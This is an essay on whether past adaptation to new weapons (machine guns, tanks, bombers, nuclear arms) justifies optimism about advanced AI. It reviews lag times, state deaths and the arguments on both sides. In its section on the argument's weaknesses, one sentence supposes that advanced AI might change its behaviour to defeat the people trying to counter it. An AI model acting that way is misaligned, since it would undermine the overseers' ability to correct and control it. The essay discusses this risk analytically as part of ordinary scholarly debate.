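# Does humanity's record of adapting to new weapons justify optimism about AI?

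## The argument from past weapons

Machine guns, tanks, aircraft and nuclear weapons all came into use before armies, governments and international law were ready for them. Commanders sent men forward in formations that the new weapons had made suicidal, and governments often agreed on rules only years later. Because humanity survived all these weapons despite being unprepared, some people infer that it is likely to cope with advanced AI too, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. This inference is the track-record argument, though others take the same history as a warning.

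### Military revolutions

A military revolution is a change in weapons and organisation large enough to make established ways of fighting fail. New technology alone does not qualify. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) contrasts such revolutions with railways and the telegraph, which transformed logistics and command in the nineteenth century but left battlefield doctrine largely intact. Aircraft carriers show why organisation belongs in the definition. The American and Japanese navies both had carriers and aircraft that were advanced for their time, but according to an essay from CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, the Americans gained a decisive advantage by working out new ways of using them.

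The historian Michael Roberts introduced the idea of a "military revolution" in the 1950s, and Geoffrey Parker later took it up. Both used it to explain how firearms changed warfare in early modern Europe and, with it, the power of states and the political order. Soviet theorists of the 1970s and 1980s meant something narrower by "military-technical revolution". They worried that the United States was pairing long-range sensors with precise weapons. Soviet plans for a war in Europe relied on superior numbers and successive waves of attack, and an enemy who could find and hit the later waves before they arrived would undermine both.

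Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted the Soviet idea. His office preferred the phrase "revolution in military affairs", which American defence writers still use, and gave more weight to ideas and organisation. Marshall wrote in a memorandum that technology makes a revolution possible, but "the revolution itself takes place only when new concepts of operation develop". The Gulf War of 1991, in which ground combat lasted about 100 hours, seemed to confirm this. The war also led some officials to treat precision strike as *the* revolution, although Marshall's office had seen it as one in a long series.

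Analysts still disagreed in 2026 about whether "revolution in military affairs" is a useful label. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues that Ukraine's drone war meets the definition. He reports that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties, and that an army that masses its troops now usually loses them before they reach the enemy. Mandle (2026), of the US Army War College, considers drones one more step in an older information revolution. He reports that small piloted drones destroy only 10 to 15 percent of the vehicles lost, most of them already stopped by mines or missiles, and says drones have not decided the war. Their figures conflict less than their conclusions, because Zagorodnyuk counts casualties while Mandle counts vehicles, and Mandle's evidence ends in the winter of 2024–25, before Ukraine's reported output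 of four million drones in 2025. SLDinfo's *Lessons in Military Transformation* (2026) is sceptical of the whole vocabulary because Western defence establishments have announced revolutions for four decades, and each one ran into budgets, institutions and uncooperative enemies. In October 2026, Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues discussed what qualifies as a revolution and whether it matters in the podcast *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*

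For the question about AI, the label matters mainly because it determines how many past cases count, from a handful under a strict definition to dozens under a loose one. Both definitions concern ways of fighting, not whether societies survive. A society can carry on after its army's doctrine collapses, or fall to an army that uses old methods.

### Premises and conclusions

Adaptation here means the changes in tactics, institutions, law and habits by which a society learns to live with a new weapon. It need not make the weapon less deadly. People have adapted to the hydrogen bomb through deterrence, treaties and caution, without making it harmless. The adaptation lag is the time between a weapon's first serious use and a working answer to it, and it varies widely. Zagorodnyuk writes that both sides in Ukraine introduce new systems and countermeasures at unprecedented speed, with design changes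 sometimes taking days. For nuclear weapons the lag lasted decades, if it has ended at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) recalls that Henry Kissinger set out the central difficulty in 1957, which was that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be credible. The Cuban Missile Crisis came five years later, and the main treaties on testing, proliferation and arsenal size followed.

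With these terms in hand, the track-record argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine guns, tanks, aircraft and nuclear weapons came into use before society was ready for them.
2. Society adapted to each of them.
3. Advanced AI is similar to these weapons in the ways that matter for adaptation.
4. So society will probably adapt to advanced AI.

Few people would dispute the premise that humanity was unprepared for earlier weapons. It serves mostly to answer a common reason for alarm about AI, which is that nobody is prepared for it. If nobody was prepared for the earlier weapons either, lack of preparation cannot by itself be a reason to expect disaster. The argument depends far more on the premise that AI is similar to those weapons, which is also a problem for pessimists who make the comparison. *Today’s AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation,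 criticizes warnings that compare AI to nuclear war for relying on a misleadingly simple analogy. Anyone who accepts that criticism should also doubt the comparison when it is used to reassure people.

"Society will adapt" is also ambiguous. It can mean only that the species will survive, that existing societies will survive with their states, laws and populations, or that the losses along the way will be tolerable. In the world wars, the species was never in danger, but several states and empires disappeared, and hardly anyone would call the losses tolerable. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026) puts the dead at about fifteen million in the first war and forty or fifty million in the second. Someone who cites those wars as successful adaptation is therefore claiming little more than that the species survived.

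Survival of the species can be too low a standard. Writers on the subject use "existential catastrophe" to mean either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future, and the second can happen while people are still alive. Niall Ferguson illustrates this with an example from another historian, Matthew Lowenstein. The population of American farm horses peaked at roughly 20 million between 1910 and 1920 and had fallen to 1.6 million by 1974, because engines did the work better. Horses survived mechanization as a species, but they had no say in the outcome, and the approximately seven million in the United States today are there because people are fond of them.

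Lowenstein's example also shows that the word "probably" depends on a choice of reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate the probability of a new one. If AI belongs with new weapons in general, the record of human survival is long and unbroken. If it belongs with weapons that could plausibly end civilisation, the class has very few members, and the nuclear one has a short record. If, as Lowenstein thinks, it belongs with the arrival of a more capable agent among less capable ones, the outlook is bad. The history of weapons does not settle which of these classes is right.

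### Who makes the argument

The best-known versions of the argument are about technology in general and hardly mention weapons. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), wrote that every new technology that matters "has sparked a moral panic", and gave electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples. He allowed that a panic may inflate a legitimate concern, so his claim is about how far to trust fear and leaves open how dangerous AI is. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun argued similarly in the 2023 Munk Debate on AI, saying that Socrates had opposed writing and the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press. When his opponent Yoshua Bengio said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had made the same argument about computers fifty years earlier.

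Such lists are open to the obvious objection of survivorship bias, because they leave out technologies that justified the fears. LeCun's optimism also rests on a forecast about speed. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he said in February 2026 that minds beyond the human level would probably arrive gradually, over decades. If he is right, society has a long time to adjust, which would be good news whatever happened with the printing press. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise groups AI with electricity and the internet.

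The political scientist John Mueller comes closest to making this argument about weapons. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) collects failed prophecies about them. After the gas attacks of the First World War, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, but armies almost never used gas in the Second World War. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it, but the Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired. Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to".

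This is good evidence against people who say that doom is certain. It is much weaker evidence against the warning Mueller is answering, which he gives as a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade. Even if that figure were right, humanity would most likely survive the decade. Mueller sees this, and complains that today's alarmists are "more cagey" than Morgenthau because they can say in ten years that they were 90 percent right. That is a fair complaint about accountability, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

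A prophecy may also fail because people acted on it. Dobie (2026), in the *Newsday* column *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, recounts some of the same history as a series of warnings and responses. In 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that nuclear weapons threatened humanity with extinction. Treaties and the fear of mutual destruction have since managed the danger, Dobie writes, "so far". If alarm helped bring about this restraint, Mueller's failed forecasts are a poor reason to stop being alarmed. It is hard to establish how much alarm contributed.

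Quillette's essay credits the bomb with preventing a third world war and so allowing the world's population to grow by about six billion over the following decades. It urges that superintelligent AI likewise be pursued, for the sake of the lives that AI-assisted medicine could save. Yet it also grants that such an AI might eventually destroy everyone and that people might be powerless to stop it. This amounts to arguing that the large potential benefits justify the risk, and it gives up the claim that humanity will probably be safe.

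Other writers have drawn warnings from the same episodes. In *Our AI Near-Future* (Project Syndicate, January 2025), Charles Ferguson compares AI weapons to the machine guns, artillery and gas of the First World War. Many people on both sides in 1914 expected a relatively painless war, and he fears that few political or military leaders today understand how deadly AI-driven fighting could be. He does not expect human extinction any time soon, but he rejects the idea that the harm will be tolerable. He could therefore agree on every fact with an optimist who cares only about the survival of the species.

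Niall Ferguson argues that the nuclear arms race of the late 1950s and early 1960s supports AI arms control between the United States and China, because the superpowers eased the danger by deliberate agreement. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which introduces a paper in the *European Journal of International Relations*, is about why nuclear weapons still exist. Governments built them while people disagreed over whether they were an existential threat. On that view, some of what looks like adaptation to a weapon is an inability to get rid of it.

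### A stronger version

No one appears to have published a full defence of the military version, so this section reconstructs the strongest one. It starts from the distinction between a rule of thumb and an argument in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a forum post about the Munk debate. Someone who expects the sun to rise in the east because it always has is using a rule of thumb, while someone who points out that the Earth rotates, and that reversing the rotation would take enormous force, has an argument. The post holds that "past fears of technology were unfounded" is a rule of thumb of the kind that misleads people in unusual times. A defender of the track record therefore has to explain why humanity survived past weapons and show that the same causes still operate.

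Rivalry is the most promising explanation for why people adapt to new weapons. When a weapon gives one side an advantage, the opponent it hurts has every reason to end that advantage. The strategist Colin Gray made this point in 1996 against enthusiasts for the Pentagon's revolution in military affairs, as *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) recounts. He argued that what worked yesterday may fail tomorrow "precisely because it worked yesterday", that technology spreads, and that every new capability creates a dependence that an enemy can attack. Gray meant this as a caution to the side with the advantage, but it also explains why new weapons tend to be countered. In the war in Ukraine, Russia responded to Ukrainian drones by acquiring its own, and engineers have since produced jammers, lasers and drones that ram other drones. Mandle describes a Ukrainian warning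 network of mobile phones and microphones on six-foot poles that pick up the sound of engines.

Feedback also helped people adapt. They could usually see whether a new weapon had worked, and each failure left people alive to correct it. Zagorodnyuk reports that drone operators in most Ukrainian units help modify their drones, so a defect seen at the front can lead to a new design almost at once. Civilian technology follows the same pattern more slowly. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, every American nuclear utility joined a common safety institute.

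Survivors also record what they have learned in doctrine, treaties or safety standards, so the next generation need not suffer the same harm to learn it. Because leaders want to live, they have a reason to learn from events like the Cuban missile crisis without waiting for a war.

The conditions that helped people adapt to past weapons plausibly apply to AI too. Companies and states compete, and each gains by exposing or countering a rival's systems. Small failures may come before large ones, and governments and firms can keep records. If these conditions hold, the argument doesn't require AI to resemble a machine gun, only that people can still respond to it as they did to machine guns. This argument is considerably stronger than a list of false alarms, because each cause can be checked separately.

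The mechanisms that helped people adapt to past weapons also have weak points. Rivalry produces races as readily as countermeasures, and Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers. Feedback works only if even the worst failure leaves someone able to respond. Advanced AI might also change its behaviour to defeat the people learning to counter it, which machine guns never did. Gray's own list of cautions ends with a warning against dubious historical analogy.

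Several kinds of evidence bear on the argument's premises. Case histories of armies help test whether societies adapted, and the fate of peoples destroyed by better-armed invaders shows who is left out when only survivors are counted. Nuclear near misses, events that could have led to nuclear war but did not, help to separate sound adaptation from luck. War statistics help measure the harm done. Probability theory limits what survivors can infer from their own survival. The premise that AI is similar to past weapons depends on how advanced AI differs from a weapon, what institutions have done about AI so far, and how well experts and analogies have predicted such things before.

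## How armies adapted to machine guns, tanks and aircraft

Armies took about thirteen years to find a working answer to the machine gun, two to four years to the tank and about twenty-five to the bomber. These figures start from each weapon's first serious use against an opponent of similar strength, and they depend on what counts as a working answer. An army facing a new weapon has to learn both to survive it and to use it, and may learn one long before the other.

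### The machine gun

Richard Gatling's hand-cranked gun of 1862 fired about 200 rounds a minute. In the early 1880s Hiram Maxim built a gun that reloaded itself as long as the gunner held the trigger. Colonial forces used Maxims in Africa in the 1890s, but European armies bought few for wars in Europe. *Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun* (Kenda, 2005), a thesis for the US Army's staff college, reports that Vickers was still supplying the British Army with only eleven machine guns a year in 1904.

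Armies were slow to adopt machine guns partly for practical reasons. A Russian Maxim weighed 107 pounds on its tripod and more than 500 on a wheeled carriage, and it used up ammunition faster than supply officers thought they could replace it. Rapid-fire guns also had a bad reputation from 1870, when the French placed their new multi-barrelled gun, the mitrailleuse, next to their field artillery and longer-range Prussian guns destroyed it. But officers also believed that courage decided battles. Under French regulations of 1895, infantry fixed bayonets within 400 metres of the enemy and charged from 150 metres, to drums and bugles. Douglas Haig, who later commanded the British armies in France, mocked a journalist in 1904 for doubting the effect of sword and lance in modern war.

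Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, came to the opposite conclusion. After eight years of study, he argued in six volumes published in the late 1890s that magazine rifles, smokeless powder and modern artillery had made it nearly impossible to cross open ground under fire. By one calculation he cited, a hundred men in a trench could hit 336 of 400 attackers as they crossed 300 yards. He concluded that soldiers would dig in and need a spade as much as a rifle. Bloch expected terrible slaughter at first, because commanders would have to learn this by experience, and then "a kind of stalemate" that ended in famine, bankruptcy and the break-up of society. The New Zealand Tablet's *A True Forecast* (1918) reprinted his prediction four days before the armistice.

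Bloch was right about the trenches, and the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires did collapse. He was wrong to think that such a war had become impossible because it would plainly be suicidal, and he did not foresee that armies would learn to attack successfully again within four years. His warning did reach the right people. A council of experts examined the book for the Russian war minister and recommended it for all staff officers, though one veteran general resented what Bloch had written about the bayonet.

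The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 gave armies a chance to check his reasoning. It had trenches, barbed wire and machine guns, and every great power sent observers. Kenda quotes a German correspondent who described a Japanese company of about 200 men attacking a Russian position defended by two Maxim guns. The Russians waited until the Japanese were 300 yards away, then fired about a thousand rounds in under two minutes and swept the Japanese line away. According to Kenda, the Japanese army began the war with no machine guns and ended it with many.

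Historians disagree about what the observers learned. Kenda thinks that the armies generally failed to apply what their own officers reported, and Wenger, in *Lessons Not Learned*, also concludes that the observers missed the point. HistoryNet calls that view "laughable", because staff officers studied the reports in great detail. Both views can be right if the officers noticed the firepower but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Roads to the Great War (2020), a history blog, quotes the British general Altham, who concluded that no duty was impossible for "well-trained infantry of good morale and discipline". He had some reason to think so, because the Japanese had attacked entrenched machine guns and won the war, though with terrible losses.

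Europe's armies tested Altham's belief in August 1914. On 22 August alone, about 27,000 French soldiers died. Soldiers on all sides hated digging, but by the end of the year their trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea. Trenches gave reasonable protection from machine guns to men who stayed in them, but they didn't help an army that had to advance. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Somme, British infantry left their trenches after a week-long bombardment that had failed to destroy the German defences. The British suffered more than 57,000 casualties that day, including 19,240 dead. The battle lasted five months, and Doughboy Foundation's *Tanks, Scout Planes, and Combined Arms* puts the result at six miles of ground gained and a million casualties across both sides.

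Machine guns caused many of the losses on days like these, but artillery killed more men over the whole war, so armies had to adapt to both. British army doctors attributed nearly 59 percent of the wounds in a large sample to shells and mortar bombs, 39 percent to bullets of all kinds and about 0.3 percent to the bayonet.

Attacks often began well and then failed. According to *Military Developments of World War I*, an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, a commander willing to expend the men and shells could always take the enemy's forward positions and usually the second line. By then his leading troops were exhausted and his guns were near the limit of their range. Horses had to drag the guns forward over ground that the bombardment had wrecked, while the defender brought up reserves by road and rail. Armies tried using a creeping barrage, a line of shellfire that moved forward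 on a timetable with the infantry close behind it. This got men across no man's land but tied them to the timetable. Radio was still primitive, so requests to change the timetable went by messenger and could take hours.

Many of the ideas that broke the deadlock were available by 1915. In May, a French captain, André Laffargue, proposed sending small teams with grenades and light machine guns ahead of the main attack to find and silence the German machine guns. The French and British armies paid little attention. The Germans captured his pamphlet on the idea and printed a translation in the summer of 1916. By then, their own Captain Rohr had spent a year training assault squads on similar lines. Colonel Georg Bruchmüller worked out the artillery's part on the Eastern Front. Other commanders bombarded a position for days or weeks to destroy it, which also warned the defenders that an attack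 was coming. Bruchmüller used an intense bombardment of a few hours to stun the defenders and silence their guns just long enough for the infantry to arrive. The Germans used the combined method on a large scale at Riga in September 1917 and issued it as doctrine on 1 January 1918.

The Allies developed a similar approach that relied more on machinery. 1914-1918-online's *On the Road to Modern War* credits the British with first combining infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft into a modern team coordinated by radio. An infantry commander from August 1914 would have been bewildered by the battlefield of August 1918, but a commander from 1918 could have followed the broad outlines of a battle in 1940.

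The political scientist Stephen Biddle calls these methods the "modern system". Soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and commanders hold reserves in depth. Biddle argues that since 1918 this system has limited the damage from each new weapon for armies that can master it, while the rest have suffered more with every improvement in firepower. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he calculates that a hundred artillery rounds caused about two casualties in the First World War, three in the Second and eight in Ukraine. That is a small rise for a century of improvements in guns and ways of finding targets. The Ukrainian figure is uncertain because it relies on Kyiv's own estimate of Russian casualties and assumes that artillery caused 85 percent of them. Biddle was also writing in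 August 2023, before drones began causing most of the deaths, as Zagorodnyuk describes. The long-term comparison still supports him, and it suggests that some armies adapted to firepower but many never did.

### The tank

The British first used tanks on the Somme on 15 September 1916, in small numbers, and the surprise soon wore off. Erich Ludendorff, who largely directed the German war effort, decided that the tank was little more than a nuisance. His army trained gun crews to fire at tanks, built obstacles and introduced a two-man anti-tank rifle. The British made their first mass tank attack at Cambrai on 20 November 1917 and broke deep into the German lines. Ten days later the Germans counterattacked with their new infantry tactics and recovered much of the ground.

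Most of the British tanks at Amiens in August 1918 were out of action after one day. The British had 414 ready on the first day, 145 on the second, 85 on the third, 38 on the fourth and six by 12 August. Biddle counts this as a 98 percent loss, though German gunfire and unreliable engines both contributed. Carter (2026), in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech*, dates the tank's effective use to 1918, after two years of trials and improvement. Soldiers continued to disagree about how much tanks had mattered. J. F. C. Fuller, a British general and tank enthusiast, thought Germany would have won in early 1918 if it had put all its factories to work on tanks and field guns. Another British general, Hubert Essame, asked why the Germans had advanced so much further without tanks that spring than the Allies did with them later.

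Britain came out of the First World War with more experience of tanks than almost anyone, but used them badly in the Second. For decades people blamed conservative generals for ignoring a few advocates of armoured warfare, an account that one of those advocates, Basil Liddell Hart, did much to spread. Historians began to challenge it in the 1980s. Kendrick Kuo argues in his dissertation, *Military Magic*, that the British army was, if anything, too keen on tanks. It formed armoured brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with very little help from infantry or artillery. The Germans, by contrast, added motor vehicles and radios to the combined-arms methods of 1918.

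In May 1940 France and Britain together had more tanks than Germany, and generally better ones. The Allies scattered their tanks along the front, while the Germans concentrated theirs in panzer divisions and aimed them at decisive points. France fell in six weeks, which surprised even most German planners, who had expected a long war of attrition. Tuck (2023), a strategist at King's College London, points out that the German army used more horses in the Second World War than the British army did in the First, contrary to the myth encouraged by the victory that a fully mechanized army swept aside an old-fashioned one.

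Defenders eventually learned to stop massed tanks. At Kursk in July 1943, the Soviet army stopped German armour with deep belts of mines, anti-tank guns and entrenched infantry, backed by tank reserves. By Biddle's figures, Germany lost 113 percent of its tanks that year, which was possible only because its factories kept replacing them. But this defence came too late to save the French Third Republic, which had fallen in 1940. When people say that society adapted to the tank, they are describing the experience of the coalition that won.

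The contest between tanks and anti-tank defences continued after Kursk. Guided missiles did so much damage to Israeli armour in 1973 that many commentators declared the tank obsolete, but in 1991 American tanks went through the Iraqi army with hardly any losses. In Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps*, Herb Lin, a Stanford security scholar, warns against the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one breakthrough can bring permanent advantage, and his warning applies equally to breakthroughs in defence.

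### Aircraft

Aircraft developed faster than machine guns or tanks. Armies used them only for reconnaissance in 1914, but by 1918 they had separate types for scouting, bombing and air combat. The two sides together lost 37 aircraft on the Western Front in September 1915 and 832 in August 1918. Biddle, in a longer essay that Vandenbroeck reposted, gives the life expectancy of a new British pilot in 1917 as eleven days. Training accounted for close to half of the Royal Flying Corps' pilot deaths.

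Navies were slower to see what aircraft could do. The political scientist Michael Horowitz says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War* that the British invented the aircraft carrier and then treated it as a spotter for battleships. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank two of Britain's most powerful warships off Malaya.

The bombing of cities frightened the public, and governments tried to regulate it before anyone had done it from an aeroplane. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. The ban lapsed, and when a second conference renewed it in 1907, Germany, France and Russia did not join. In 1911 an Italian airman in Libya dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane. German airships raided London from 1915 and German bombers from 1917, killing about 1,400 people in Britain by the end of the war. That was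 few compared with the deaths in the trenches, but many were civilians in a capital that no foreign army had reached for centuries.

The Italian general Giulio Douhet concluded that bombers would decide the next war by attacking the enemy's cities, and British and American air planners adopted much of his thinking. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He said the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own.

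British officials assumed that each ton of bombs would kill or injure about fifty people, a figure they had taken from the raids of the First World War. By 1937 they were planning for a sixty-day German attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At fifty casualties a ton, those numbers imply 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. A group of psychiatrists expected mental breakdowns to outnumber physical injuries by three to one.

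The Blitz itself lasted about eight months from September 1940 and killed roughly 43,000 civilians. German bombing killed about 60,000 in the whole war, including deaths from the later flying bombs and rockets. The psychiatric wards stayed largely empty. The Luftwaffe did drop tens of thousands of tons of bombs, so officials' worst error was in how many people they expected each ton to kill. They had based that figure on a handful of raids on crowded streets where people had no shelters and little warning.

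Better defences also help explain the difference. British engineers first showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft in 1935, and by 1940 a chain of radar stations was sending warnings to control rooms that directed the fighters. As a result, the Germans lost so many aircraft in daylight raids that they turned mainly to bombing by night, when they could hit almost nothing smaller than a city. The government also moved about a million and a half people out of the cities in September 1939 and handed out huge numbers of gas masks and steel shelters. Baldwin was still nearly right about night raids, since most bombers got through until the defenders had good airborne radar in 1941, but a country that had prepared could endure the damage.

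Britain's fear of bombing proved exaggerated. Historians often cite it as one reason Britain was reluctant to fight in 1938, but it also helped persuade the government to fund radar, fighters and shelters. The forecast looks less absurd given the toll in Germany, where estimates of the dead from Allied bombing range from about 350,000 to 600,000. That bombing lasted five years and involved far larger fleets than Germany ever sent against Britain.

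International law lagged behind the technology of bombing. Jurists at The Hague drafted rules in 1923 that would have forbidden bombing to terrorize civilians, but no government adopted them. No binding treaty banned bombarding a whole city as if it were a single military target until the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

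### The lags compared

The tank has two rows in the table because armies had to answer it twice.

| Weapon | First usable version | First serious use | First mass use | First working answer | Settled doctrine or law | Adaptation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | About 1884 | 1904, Manchuria | 1914 | 1917, Riga | 1918, German attack doctrine | 13 years |
| Early tank | 1916 | 1916, Somme | 1917, Cambrai | 1918, trained gunners and obstacles | 1918, German manual | 2 years |
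| Tank in armoured divisions | 1935 | 1939, Poland | 1940, France | 1943, Kursk | Mid-1940s, defence in depth with all arms | 4 years |
| Bomber against cities | 1911 | 1915, London | 1940 | 1940, radar and fighters, by day | 1977, treaty | 25 years |

The results depend heavily on the starting point. The machine gun's lag is thirty-three years from Maxim's invention but only three from August 1914. The treaty on bombers came sixty-two years after the first raids on London, but measured from the bomber's first mass use, the lag would be close to zero, because Britain had its daytime defence ready when the large raids came. None of the other weapons met a defence prepared in advance. People had feared the bomber for twenty years, whereas most generals of 1914 were confident they already knew how to deal with machine guns.

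The lags also did not shrink steadily over time. Armies learned more about the tank in two years of fighting than in two decades of peace. An army at war quickly learns of its mistakes by suffering losses, but in peacetime it can hold a mistaken belief until its exercises expose it.

### How many deaths belong to the lag

The First World War killed nine or ten million soldiers and several million civilians. Common estimates for the Second are around sixty million or more, higher than Quillette's figure, and most of the dead were civilians. Slow adaptation doesn't explain all these deaths. Germany murdered about six million Jews and let some three million Soviet prisoners die, mostly of hunger, disease and cold. Famine killed millions more in Asia and the Soviet Union. Better tactics against tanks and machine guns would have saved few of these people.

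Many soldiers also died after their armies had adapted. In the last hundred days of the war, in 1918, the Allies fought better than at any earlier time and gained far more ground per casualty than on the Somme, but they still suffered about a million casualties.

Slow learning caused only the deaths that armies would have avoided if they had known in 1914 what they knew in 1918. According to the encyclopedia entry on military developments, armies learned the new methods by trial and error and lost "hundreds of thousands" of lives in the process. That is a historian's phrase, not a calculation, but if it is roughly right, slow learning accounts for perhaps a tenth of the soldiers who died. The decision to fight such a war and keep fighting it accounts for far more. Faster learning might have reduced deaths if it had helped one side win quickly, but if both sides had learned early, they might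 just have killed each other more efficiently.

### Learning to kill more effectively

Armies adapted in large part by learning to use the new weapons themselves. In March 1917 the German army reorganized its infantry squads around a light machine gun, with four men to fire it and seven to maneuver. The squads used the machine gun, which had previously stopped attacks, to support their own. The German army kept the same basic squad in the Second World War.

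Bombing is a grimmer example. In 1941 a British official compared photographs with bomber crews' reports and found that only about a third of the aircraft that claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. The British responded by targeting cities, which they could hit. They studied how fires spread, improved the mix of incendiary and explosive bombs, and in July 1943 killed close to 40,000 people in Hamburg. In March 1945 American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 in Tokyo in one night. From an air force's point of view, this was a successful adaptation because it had noticed a failure, measured it and corrected it, but the correction was a disaster for the people in the cities.

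Adaptation in this sense gives little reason for optimism about a dangerous technology. The feedback that helps defenders also helps attackers, and nothing guarantees that the defenders will learn faster. Britain's defenders did in 1940, at least against daytime air raids, but those in Germany and Japan did not.

### When innovation backfired

Some armies adapted eagerly and became weaker. Kuo argues that this happens when a service takes on more commitments while its money and manpower shrink. Its officers then gamble on a radical new capability, exaggerate what it can do, and cut older capabilities to pay for it. In war they discover that the new capability cannot do the job alone and that they have lost the old skills.

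Kuo's main example is Britain's desert war of 1941–42. British tanks repeatedly advanced against German anti-tank guns without enough infantry or artillery to deal with them, and units had to relearn how to combine tanks, infantry and artillery. Kuo also looks at how American preparations for strategic air war served the Navy and the Air Force in Korea, and at the "pentomic" division, which the US Army designed for nuclear battlefields in the 1950s and soon abandoned. Three comparisons cannot establish how common such failures are. The political scientist Stephen Rosen searched for harmful innovations in the American military and reported no clear-cut case. But most scholars in the field have chosen to study successful innovations, so the literature is a poor guide to the failure rate.

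According to Kuo's theory, the rivalry that is supposed to make people adapt can also make an army desperate, and desperate organizations test their ideas badly. Failing to change is no safer, and Horowitz thinks many leading powers fell behind because they took their superiority for granted. The German armoured forces of 1940 seem to have differed from the British ones less in their willingness to change than in how much of their existing military skills they kept.

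### Hindsight and missing counterfactuals

People at the time did not know which forecasts would prove right. Tuck complains that military historians tend to explain a surprising defeat by saying that the losers clung to an old way of war while the winners had grasped the new one. Bloch seems prescient because the Western Front settled into trenches. If the Germans had taken Paris in September 1914, as they nearly did, he might be remembered as another civilian who had misjudged the soldiers. By 1940 Allied commanders had learned his lesson thoroughly and expected something closer to the trench warfare of 1914–18. The lesson had been correct for that war, but it contributed to their defeat in 1940.

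Hindsight also affects the choice of dates. Riga counts as the first working answer to the machine gun because its methods later spread to other armies. At the time, it was one German victory over a Russian army that was already falling apart. Germany lost the war fourteen months later.

A harder problem is that nobody can rerun events with one thing changed. Fuller and Essame could argue about the tank for decades because nobody could see how 1918 would have gone if Germany had had hundreds of tanks, or the Allies none. The same problem weakens the most encouraging case, the bombing of Britain. British officials predicted 600,000 deaths, the government prepared, and a small fraction of that number died. An optimist can say that the danger was never so great, and a pessimist can say that alarm and preparation averted it. The low death rate per ton of bombs suggests that the forecasts were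 badly wrong, but many people were in shelters or had left the cities when the bombs fell, so the preparations partly explain the low rate.

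## States and peoples destroyed by new weapons

Britain, France and Germany survived their terrible mistakes with machine guns and tanks, but many societies that met a new weapon unprepared no longer exist. In the five centuries after 1500, the human population grew enormously, while hundreds of independent states disappeared and some peoples nearly died out. The record of adaptation therefore looks very different for the species, for states and for peoples.

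### Counting dead states

The best-known counts of European states come from the sociologist Charles Tilly. First Things' *State-formation* gives them as five hundred independent political units in 1500 and twenty-something in 1900. The starting number depends on what counts as a state. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018), which also draws on Tilly, puts it between 80 and 500 for 1490, against about 30 in 1890. On either count, most of Europe's states disappeared as cannon, muskets and standing armies spread.

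Many scholars have blamed the new ways of fighting for the disappearance of small states, arguing that only large states could afford siege guns, modern fortresses and mass armies. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) tests this with data on European states from 1100 to 1790 and finds that small states were more likely to survive than large ones before, during and after the military revolution. Rich cities could buy guns and hire soldiers, and in the fifteenth century Venice collected 60 percent more revenue than France. The data end just before Napoleon abolished most of the small German states, and the unification of Italy and Germany later removed many of the rest. Tilly's totals are therefore a poor guide to how many states fell because they were badly armed.

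The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines state death as "a state's formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state". A state can die in this sense without anyone being hurt, and it can survive a massacre of its people. Kinstler (2026), in *איך מדינות מתות*, a Hebrew version of her essay on state death, reports that 66 of the 207 states in Fazal's data had died by 2000, most of them violently. The worst period was from 1816 to 1945, when a state disappeared every three years on average and about a quarter of all states died violently.

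Fazal's statistical study *State Death in the International System* (2004) found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. This fits poorly with both the pessimistic view that the better-armed side always wins and the optimistic view that states survived by keeping up with new weapons. Weapons are not prominent among the causes of state death Fazal identifies. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up Poland in this way between 1772 and 1795. States without strong diplomatic ties to the colonial powers were also in more danger.

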